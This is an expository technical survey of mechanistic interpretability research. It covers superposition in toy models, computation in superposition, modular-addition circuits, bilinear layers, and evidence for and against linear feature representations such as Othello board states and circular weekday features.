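Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x lists the strengths of n features. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1, and the features are sparse if that probability is high. A matrix W compresses the input to d numbers, h = Wx, where d is smaller than n. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction that stores feature i. The network then tries to rebuild the input with the same matrix, transposed:

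x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Storage is therefore linear and recovery is not. Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading of feature i is

‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ,

where the first term is the signal and the sum is interference.

For comparison, the researchers trained a version without the ReLU. They give its loss as roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Representing more features lowers the first sum, but overlap between them raises the second. Take five equally important features and two dimensions. Storing two features orthogonally and dropping the other three costs 3. Five evenly spaced unit vectors cost nothing in the first sum but 7.5 in the second. Shortening them reduces the interference but also weakens the signal, and at the best length the total is again 3.

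*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that no linear readout can get below n − d, which is 3 here, even with a separate matrix for reading. The best linear version projects the input onto d directions. If the features differ in importance or occur together, the best directions are the first d principal components, along which the data, weighted by importance, vary most. Sparsity doesn't help, because for independent features it multiplies both sums by the same factor and leaves the best W unchanged.

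A ReLU removes negative interference on an inactive feature by setting it to zero. The smallest example has two features in one dimension, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature whenever the second is off, and ReLU(−h) recovers the second whenever the first is off. Both readings fail only when both features are on.

Shi and colleagues analyze this case for binary features that are each on with probability p. Sharing the dimension gives an expected squared error of 2p², while storing one feature and reading the other as zero gives an error of p, so sharing is better when p is below ½. At p = 0.05, the ReLU recovers about 95% of each feature's variance, and this fraction approaches 100% as p falls. The best affine readout recovers exactly half at every p, because the other feature accounts for half of the variance of h. A mediocre score from a linear probe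 therefore doesn't show that a network has stored a feature poorly.

In toy models trained with 20 features and five dimensions, the versions with and without a ReLU both stored the five most important features orthogonally when features were dense. As features became sparser, the ReLU version began to store the less important ones in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and eventually put all 20 in superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes two phases when features are equally important: a partial phase, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions but still drops some, and a full phase, in which it stores them all.

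### Five features in a plane

When Elhage and colleagues trained the model on five equally important features and two dimensions, with each feature active 5% of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon. Suppose the directions are unit vectors at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, numbered 1 to 5. Neighbours have an inner product of cos 72° = 0.309, and all other pairs have an inner product of cos 144° = −0.809. A bias of −0.309 cancels the interference that a feature of strength 1 causes in its neighbours.

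| Active features (strength 1) | Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raw reading | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 | Output | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | Raw reading | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | Raw reading | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | Output | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

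When a single feature is active with strength 1, the network identifies it correctly but outputs 0.691. Trained models compensate by using longer vectors. Making each vector about 1.2 times as long and setting the bias to −0.447 would bring the output to 1. The bias also breaks the scaling rule. With unit vectors, a feature of strength 0.5 produces an output of 0.191, and any feature weaker than 0.309 produces an output of 0.

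The network reproduces two neighbouring features exactly when both are active. If the two active features are 144° apart, it outputs zero for both and a positive value for the inactive feature between them. Measured from an all-zero input, the interaction term is −0.691 for outputs 1 and 3 and 0.309 for output 2, so the failure of additivity is as large as the signals themselves.

A better decoder couldn't fix this, because w₁ + w₃ equals 0.618w₂. Features 1 and 3 together produce exactly the same activation as feature 2 alone at strength 0.618, so a decoder that returns the sparsest explanation would also return feature 2. Five of the ten possible pairs have this problem.

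These failures are rare when features are sparse. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then 77% of inputs have no active feature and 20% have one. About 1% have exactly two active features, with directions 144° apart. If the network stored only two features, it would miss at least one active feature on 14% of inputs.

Interference can still cause errors, because small changes to several other features can add up in the reading of one feature. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed, their models became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors.

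### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a layer needs if it must recover every input with at most k active features out of n. This is a worst-case requirement, unlike the average error in the toy model. The answer depends on the decoder (the table leaves out constant factors):

| Decoder | Dimensions | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One linear probe per feature | (k²/ε²) log n are enough; (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary for fixed ε | Every reading within ε of the true strength, which lies between −1 and 1. The lower bound holds for a fixed ε below ½, many features and few active ones (k at most of order log n) |
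| Search for a sparse input that fits | k log(n/k) are enough | Exact recovery, with a suitable storage matrix, such as a random one |

The search comes from compressed sensing, an older field of mathematics. It finds the feature vector with the smallest sum of absolute strengths among all those that would produce the observed activation. This requires solving an optimization problem for each input, whereas a linear probe computes a single inner product.

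To show that linear probes can work, Garg and colleagues choose random storage directions and use the same directions as probes. In enough dimensions, any two directions have an inner product below ε/k, so k active features together disturb a reading by less than ε. By the formula in their proof, about 26,000 dimensions are enough for a million features with ten active at once and errors below 0.5. The number of active features affects this figure much more than the total number does. Allowing 20 active features quadruples it, while raising the total to a trillion less than doubles it.

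The lower bound holds because a matrix close to the identity must have high rank. The matrix of inner products between probes and storage directions has rank at most d. If d is too small, some probe overlaps noticeably with the storage directions of at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so if those k features are active together, their interference adds up to more than ε.

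Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't lower this bound for binary features. If the ReLU's output separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it, a threshold on the linear reading does too. This is compatible with the toy model, where the ReLU reduces average error by removing frequent small interference. The pentagon identifies each feature correctly when only one is active, but fails the worst-case test once two may be active.

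### Features that occur together

In the pentagon example, features are independent, but real features often occur together. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, features that always appeared together had orthogonal directions if there was room and neighbouring directions otherwise. Features that never appeared together had opposite directions.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a Wikipedia passage. They found that interference can help. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so if their directions overlap, the presence of one correctly raises the reading of the other.

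Context strongly affected how well the network recovered words related to the Beatles. The network barely recovered such a word when the input contained no others, but it recovered more than half of the variance in real passages. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words helped the network recover it. The ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false positives in similar passages that lacked the word.

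Prieto and colleagues distinguish linear superposition, in which a linear decoder can recover overlapping features, from nonlinear superposition, in which only a nonlinear decoder can. The words for the twelve months formed a circle, with each month near the months it often occurs with, and a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98. At a threshold of R² = 0.5, a network with 800 dimensions stored the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and 4,073 in nonlinear superposition.

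Tight compression and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, both favour storing features linearly, by projecting them onto principal components, over filtering out interference with a ReLU. For n features in d dimensions, the ReLU method needs a direction of about unit length for each feature, so its squared weights add up to about n, while those of the projection add up to only d. In a test with 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network would, but networks with six to ten dimensions arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

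### Computing with stored features

Later layers also have to compute new features from the stored ones. The "both on" neuron from the XOR network does this for one pair of binary features, but giving every pair of n features its own neuron would take about n²/2 neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that one layer can make "both on" readable for every pair with far fewer neurons if n is large and only a few features are active.

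In this construction, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it responds whenever at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging all the neurons connected to both A and B gives an estimate of "A and B". Suppose there are 100 such neurons, and three of them are also connected to C. If A and C are on but B is off, those three neurons output 1 and the average is 0.03 instead of 0. If all three features are on, the average is 1.03 instead of 1. This is computation in superposition, in which each pair of features uses many neurons and shares them with other pairs.

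For a fixed number of active features, about log⁸n/ε² neurons are enough to keep every reading within ε. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the theorem requires about √n/ε² neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both results are for very large n. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸n, with logarithms to base 2, is about 25 billion for a million features. That is a twentieth of the number of pairs of features, but for ε = 0.1 the factor of 1/ε² multiplies it by 100, so the total exceeds the number of pairs.

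An error below ½ is harmless if a threshold follows, but errors can build up when one computation feeds another. A feature is linearly separable if some threshold on a linear reading distinguishes on from off, but this is not enough for further computation. Hänni and colleagues show that two such features can have an AND that no MLP layer makes linearly separable, because the gap between on and off may be arbitrarily small. Features readable to within a small ε avoid this problem. For deep networks, Hänni and colleagues add correction layers that push readings back towards 0 and 1. A network of width d can then imitate a sparse circuit of width about d^1.5 on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

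The number of dimensions needed can also depend on how errors are counted. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, show that keeping the expected number of wrong outputs near zero can take more dimensions than making every output correct with high probability. The outputs share the same noisy readings, so they tend to fail together. If one case in a million produced ten million errors and the rest produced none, the average would be ten errors per case, even though all outputs would be correct in 99.9999% of cases.

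A layer can compute far fewer features than it can store. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) established the first lower bounds on the network size needed to compute in superposition. One applies to architectures whose weights can be set to compute any ordered list of N ANDs. Specifying the order takes about N log N bits, and a few d × d weight matrices of fixed precision hold about d² bits, so N can be at most about d²/log d. The same layer could store a number of features exponential in d. The bound applies to the whole family of tasks, and a particular task may need a smaller network.

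Showing that training finds such solutions was harder. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which normally takes two ReLUs per feature, and found neurons shared among several features. A later toy model seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 features with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced that model's advantage to its architecture, which mixed other inputs into each target. Without the mixing, the model did no better than one that handled 50 features and ignored the rest.

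Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and changed the training loss from the second to the fourth power of the error. Errors of 1 on half the features and errors of 0.707 on all of them give the same mean squared error, but the mean fourth power is half as large when the error is spread evenly. The new network computed all 100 features about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that computed only 50.

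Each feature activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation values to another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the other feature in every case tested. The outputs were consistently too small, because scaling them down also reduces interference with inactive features. With the ordinary squared-error loss, the same network went back to handling half the features.

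### What a direction leaves out

The direction wᵢ shows what feature i adds to an activation but not which probe reads the feature, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy". Garg and colleagues construct more extreme cases, in which every feature can be read accurately even though its probe is almost orthogonal to its storage direction and the storage directions of different features are almost parallel. They do this by adding one long vector to every storage direction and a different long vector to every probe. If all storage directions and probes have lengths close to 1, a feature's probe and storage direction must nearly coincide. Without such a limit, the angle between two storage directions is a poor guide to interference, which depends on the angle between one feature's storage direction and the other's probe.

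Two networks can also look more different than they are if they store the same features along different directions. Standard linear measures of similarity depend on how the stored directions overlap, according to *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026). If two networks store the same 1,000 features along independent random directions in 100 dimensions, their similarity is only about 0.1 on a scale where identical representations score 1. If the features are compared after a sparse decoder has recovered them, the networks match.

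Weights calculated from directions have a similar problem. In the pentagon, WᵀW contains a weight of 0.309 between neighbours, even if the features are unrelated. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes such weights as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole model.

Interpreting an activation also requires knowing which features tend to occur together. The activation 0.618w₂ can come from feature 2 alone or from features 1 and 3 together. Feature 2 is the better guess if features are sparse and independent, but that guess is usually wrong if features 1 and 3 usually appear together. The sparse dictionaries that researchers use to find features in real models are also designed to explain each activation with few features.

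## Modular addition, a task that needs multiplication

Adding two numbers modulo n means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by n. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 14, which becomes 2. For n = 2, the task is XOR. Networks have to multiply to do modular addition. Small networks learn it for much larger n, and researchers have worked out in detail how they do it.

### Adding angles

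Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and found that it places numbers on circles. The embedding matrix turns a into cos wa and sin wa, where w = 2πk/n and the whole number k is the frequency. Adding a and b modulo n then amounts to adding two angles. The cosine and sine of the total angle are

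cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb,

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.

The network scores each possible answer c by

cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc,

which is largest when c is correct. For a given c, cos wc and sin wc are constants, so this last step is linear in the two numbers already computed.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°, and 9 + 5 works out as follows:

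| | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (270°) | 0 | −1 |
| 5 (150°) | −0.866 | 0.5 |
| 9 + 5 | 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 | (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866 |

The results are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2 o'clock. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.866, so a small error could change which answer is chosen. Networks therefore add the scores from several frequencies. Adding the frequency k = 5, for which each hour is 150°, raises the score of the correct answer to 2 and lowers those of its neighbours to 0. The next-highest score is then 1, for the answers 0 and 4.

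*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that a number of random frequencies proportional to log n is enough to separate the correct answer clearly from the rest. The number of frequencies in the paper's trained networks also grew roughly with log n, except in networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, which used all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies.

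### Why the separate sines and cosines are not enough

A linear probe can read cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb from the two embeddings. But any affine combination of them is a function of a plus a function of b, so its interaction term for changes in a and b is 0. For cos w(a+b) on the clock, with a and b each moving from 0 to 6, the interaction term is

cos 360° − cos 180° − cos 180° + cos 0° = 4.

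The best affine fit over all pairs is the constant 0, because cos w(a+b) averages to 0 over all b for any fixed a. The four separate readings therefore explain none of the variation in cos w(a+b).

If every score is a function of a plus a function of b, choosing the answer with the highest score can't solve modular addition, just as it couldn't solve XOR. Averaged over all pairs, the correct answer's score equals the score of the answer one higher, so the correct answer can't always score highest.

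### Multiplying with squares and ReLUs

Squares are enough to build a product, because

(u + v)² − (u − v)² = (u² + 2uv + v²) − (u² − 2uv + v²) = 4uv.

A network can form u + v and u − v with a matrix, square each one and subtract the second square from the first, which gives 4uv. The squaring acts on one number at a time, like the nonlinearity in an ordinary MLP.

Two ReLUs can roughly replace the square, since ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|. Replacing the squares in the formula with absolute values gives |u + v| − |u − v|, which has the same sign as uv but a magnitude of twice the smaller of |u| and |v|. For u = 3 and v = −1, it gives 2 − 4 = −2, whereas 4uv is −12. More ReLUs give a better fit. Eight can approximate z² to within 1/49 between −1 and 1, using seven straight pieces. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) uses this kind of approximation to construct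 a two-layer ReLU network for the task.

Trained networks spread the work over many neurons. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied an MLP with one hidden layer and n = 23. Each neuron receives a cosine of a plus a cosine of b, with the same frequency and the same phase φ:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ).

The right-hand side contains half the angle that the network needs, and squaring a cosine doubles its angle, because cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2. If a neuron squares its input and has output weight cos(wc + 2φ) for answer c, it adds the following to that answer's score:

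cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [cos w(a+b−c) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is the signal. The other two depend on φ and cancel when the neurons' phases are evenly spread. Three neurons with phases of 0°, 120° and 240° are enough to cancel them exactly. He and colleagues found that the phases in their network were spread almost evenly and that the output phases were twice the input phases, as the formula requires. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with random phases also gives the correct answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows.

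The trained network used ReLU, which equals (x + |x|)/2. Without retraining the network, He and colleagues replaced ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴ and eˣ, but fell to about chance with x (4.1%) and x³ (3.6%). So nonlinearity is not sufficient. Cubing cannot double the angle, because the cube of cos θ contains only cos θ and cos 3θ.

### Opposite numbers

This method gives a weak signal for some pairs because of the factor cos²(w(a−b)/2), or |cos(w(a−b)/2)| with ReLU. When a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their positions add up to nearly zero and the signal almost disappears. For 9 and 3 on the clock, it disappears completely. If n is odd, the factor is never exactly zero, and a pair with a weak signal at one frequency may have a strong one at another.

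Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a further correction in transformers with fixed attention and n = 59. Their neurons also contained a small component at twice the main frequency. Up to a positive constant, it adds

−cos w(a−b) · cos w(a+b−c) = −½ cos w(2a−c) − ½ cos w(2b−c)

to the score of c. For opposite numbers, cos w(a−b) is close to −1, so the correct answer gains. The right-hand side is a function of a plus a function of b, which means that the correction is additive and can come from the linear half of ReLU. The measurements fit this. Using only the |x| half, the scores followed the formula with the weakness (R² = 0.99), but with the whole ReLU they followed plain cos w(a+b−c) more closely (R² = 0.98).

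Yip and colleagues interpret the sum over neurons as numerical integration, in which each neuron contributes one rectangle under a curve. In their main model, the sum differed from the exact integral by 3–5%. In 100 of the 151 models they trained, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, and errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 models. The error bounds they could prove from the main model's weights, without running it on every input, were much looser, at 48–70%.

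### The original evidence

Nanda and colleagues' transformer had four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and no layer normalization. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorized the training pairs and generalized to the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay known as grokking.

The final network used five frequencies. The matrix from neurons to scores had almost no effect outside ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. For 433 of the neurons, a quadratic polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. Nanda and colleagues then edited the network to test whether it relied on these patterns:

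| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b) terms in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Replace the softmax in attention with a linear fit | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than uniform guessing, which would give a loss of 4.73. Removing everything except those directions slightly improved its performance.

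Attention can also multiply. Suppose a head gives weight A to the first number and 1 − A to the second, with A = ½ + α(cos wa − cos wb). If it carries the cosines forward, its output is

A cos wa + (1 − A) cos wb = ½(cos wa + cos wb) + α(cos wa − cos wb)²,

and the square contains the product cos wa · cos wb. Nanda and colleagues found weights of nearly this form, with similar sine terms. Since a linear fit could replace the softmax, the useful nonlinearity was the multiplication of attention weights by values. But only two heads produced such products, each at one frequency, while the other two together passed on the plain sines and cosines. The products for the other three frequencies must therefore have come from the MLP.

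### What the first layer computes

McCracken and colleagues later examined the inputs to the neurons, before the ReLU, in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. A sinusoid in a plus a sinusoid in b fitted nearly all first-layer neurons well. This sum has no interaction term, so in these neurons the ReLU supplies the whole interaction between a and b. Later layers of the transformers also needed terms such as cos w(a+b). These results are compatible with the quadratic polynomials of 2023, which described the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU.

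This raised doubts about a distinction that Zhong, Liu and colleagues drew in 2023. In their account, transformers with learned attention add angles before the MLP (the "clock" algorithm), whereas those with fixed attention only add positions on the circle (the "pizza" algorithm). In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues trained 703 networks of each type. In both types, the first-layer inputs mostly formed a filled disc, the shape made by adding two points on a circle. The clock algorithm would have produced only the circle. Some neurons in the networks with learned attention also received a cos w(a+b) term, and the researchers conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinear layer.

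Their claim that the two types are "nearly the same" is too strong, because the average of one of their measures differed clearly between the types, although the measure could not classify every network correctly. It compares how the scores respond to changes in the two embeddings. A third design, an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side instead of their sum, kept all four sines and cosines separate. Its neurons responded about equally strongly to all pairs, including opposite numbers.

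The circle algorithm also explains modular multiplication if each number is written as a power of a fixed base, because multiplying powers adds their exponents. Modulo 5, for example, 3 = 2³ and 4 = 2², so 3 × 4 = 2⁵ = 2. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained to multiply use only a few frequencies when analyzed in terms of these exponents, although they had seemed to use all frequencies at once.

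The theory of how training finds these solutions is less complete. He and colleagues explain why each neuron in a wide network settles on one frequency, but *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron need not do so.

### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer multiplies exactly. It applies two matrices to the input and multiplies the results entry by entry, which the symbol ⊙ denotes:

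g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

If x contains the sines and cosines of wa and wb, W can select cos wa and V can select cos wb, and a bilinear MLP multiplies the two. Sums and differences of four such products give the cosine and sine of w(a + b) exactly. The MLP then applies an output matrix to the products. It is homogeneous of degree 2 in x, so reversing the sign of x leaves the output unchanged.

Each output is a weighted sum of products xᵢxⱼ, or xᵀQx for a matrix Q. Putting these matrices together for all outputs gives a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional array with one number for each output and each pair of inputs. Since xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ, Q can be symmetric, and the interaction term for changes u and v is then

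2uᵀQv.

This interaction term is the same at every starting point x, unlike that of a ReLU. An analyst can therefore calculate from the weights alone how any two directions interact, and a single layer has no interactions among three or more directions.

A symmetric matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors vᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ, so each output is also a sum of separate squares:

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)².

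For the product x₁x₂, the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues ½ and −½. The weighted sum of squares is then ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², which is the earlier formula for a product.

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) applied this decomposition to a classifier of handwritten digits. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and many of the top eigenvectors looked like parts of the digit when drawn as images. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. In models trained without added noise, the eigenvectors revealed overfitting to stray pixels near the edges. Without running the model, the researchers used these eigenvectors to design masks that caused errors.

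Another test used a puzzle with a known answer. A network labelled an image "true" if the image resembled a secret target or the target's negative. In a bilinear network trained on the same task, one eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and its eigenvector showed the target. However, the method could not analyze the puzzle's original network, which was not bilinear.

For language models, Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions and describe each activation with a few of them. In a small model trained on children's stories, they studied a feature that was active on words such as "not" and made positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. Its strongest interactions paired negation with negative sentiment, and neither had much effect alone. A sentiment feature on its own activated the two main eigenvectors about equally, and the squared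 activations nearly cancelled when weighted by the eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Predictions from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's strength. The researchers acknowledge that they cherry-picked this example.

In three language models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors predicted most features with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. But the result depended heavily on the autoencoder. In one test, training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but hardly changed the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

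Bilinear layers performed nearly as well in these tests as SwiGLU layers, which many current models use. SwiGLU passes one of the two factors through a smooth nonlinear function before multiplying. In a model with about 30 million parameters, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU after training on the same amount of data, but the gap was only 0.001 when both versions trained for the same amount of time. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the nonlinear function during further training. Its loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a version that received the same training without the conversion.

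The exact description covers only one layer at a time. Each bilinear layer doubles the degree, so ten in a row give a polynomial of degree 1,024, and a transformer also has attention and normalization between its MLPs. Biases add linear and constant terms, which break the scaling rule. The analyst also needs to know which output directions matter. In deep models, these directions usually come from a sparse autoencoder, which depends on data as well as weights. An eigenvector also may not correspond to a single feature, because the eigenvectors for one output are orthogonal and features in superposition are not.

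## Days of the week, board states and other tests of features as directions

The modular addition networks store each number as a point on a circle, which takes two dimensions. Under the original linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a single direction. Whether a circle counts against the hypothesis depends on which properties of a linear map a given version of it requires.

### What would refute each form

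Lewis Smith's *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) introduced the distinction between the strong form (all features are directions) and the weak form (some are). The weak form allows any number of exceptions, but a single feature stored in some other way would refute the strong form. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, because finding many linear features doesn't show that the rest are linear too.

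Even the strong form is hard to test if its defenders can redefine "feature" after each counterexample. Smith defines a feature as a direction with a specific function in the model. Under this definition, a mechanism that researchers can't usefully describe with such directions is evidence against the strong form.

Smith also doubts that a network needs a representation of everything it knows. A chess program might use a collection of circuits and rules of thumb to move knights correctly, with no direction that represents the rule. The argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If all knowledge had to be explicit, some mechanism would have to read and apply each explicit rule, and that mechanism's knowledge would need its own representation. The chain has to end in a mechanism that behaves correctly without an explicit representation of how to do so. In a later review of the essay,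 Smith wrote that its title should have said "is wrong" instead of "could be wrong".

### A board that looked nonlinear

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal moves from the list of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly. This looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

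In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg reached a different result with the same model by changing the feature. They used linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or empty from the current player's point of view, rather than as black, white or empty.

| Method | Accuracy at the first of eight points in the model | Best accuracy |
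|---|---|---|
| Guess the most common state of each square | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The XOR problem explains the gap. Black plays on odd turns, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd turn or "yours" on an even one. Colour is therefore the XOR of ownership and turn parity, which no affine map of those two features can compute. The nonlinear probe could compute it with its hidden layer of ReLUs, so the board's representation may have looked nonlinear because of a step that happened in the probe.

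Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model used the new feature, which matters because changing a feature to fit a hypothesis could make the hypothesis untestable. In 1,000 test positions, they changed the owner of one disc by adding the probe's direction to the residual stream, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the change to 0.10 with it. The earlier study's method, which adjusted the activations in several steps of gradient descent, averaged 0.12 errors. When Nanda and colleagues removed a disc instead, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

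Linear probes can sometimes read the board from a model that doesn't use it to choose its moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found this in a one-layer Othello model, while a model with four layers and one attention head per layer did use the board. Even the original eight-layer model seems to have ways to choose moves besides using the board. Late in the game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, although editing the board still changed its moves as expected.

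Nanda and colleagues use an example from physics to show that whether a representation is linear depends on the choice of feature. If a model computes gravity and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between two objects, that neuron represents distance nonlinearly but represents squared distance, which Newton's law uses, linearly.

### Days and months on circles

Some features need more than one dimension, no matter how a researcher labels them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. If a place's latitude and longitude were independent, the pair would be reducible. A dog's breed would also be reducible if each breed had its own direction, because a dog has only one breed.

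To find irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions that sparse autoencoders had learned. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility. Most of the other high-ranking groups had no clear interpretation, and the researchers don't know whether interpretable irreducible features are rare or their method missed them.

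They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". These tasks amount to addition modulo 7 for days and modulo 12 for months.

| Model | Weekday prompts correct (of 49) | Month prompts correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the tasks. In the other two models, the researchers replaced the point on the circle with the point for a different day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they moved the point to other positions in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

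The circle challenges the claim that features are one-dimensional, but scaling an activation still leaves the day it represents unchanged. Neighbouring days are about 51° apart, so if each day has a vector of length 1, Monday's vector has an inner product of 1 with itself, 0.62 with Tuesday's and Sunday's, and less with the others. The activation's inner products with the seven vectors therefore give one linear score per day, and the highest score identifies the day. Doubling the activation doubles all seven scores, so the same day still scores highest. Engels and colleagues found that the radius varied with a kind of intensity, and suggest that the shape is closer to a cone than to a circle.

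This is why Chris Olah counts such a feature as linear in the note for Anthropic that separated the two claims. Olah pictures a multidimensional feature as a continuous collection of rays from the origin. Each ray has a fixed meaning, and moving outward along it only makes the feature more intense. A probe or an added vector picks out one ray, so experiments with them remain evidence for linearity in this sense. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

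The reply works because the plane is small, its contents add to the model's other features, and scale means intensity. Lying in a subspace is not enough by itself, because every set of activations lies in some linear subspace, even if that is the whole space. But one plane can't represent two days at once, because the sum of Monday's and Wednesday's vectors points exactly at Tuesday, with 1.25 times the usual length. The pentagon of five features in two dimensions had the same problem.

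Seven separate weekday features could produce the same seven points. Olah suggests that a single continuous feature is the more natural description if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

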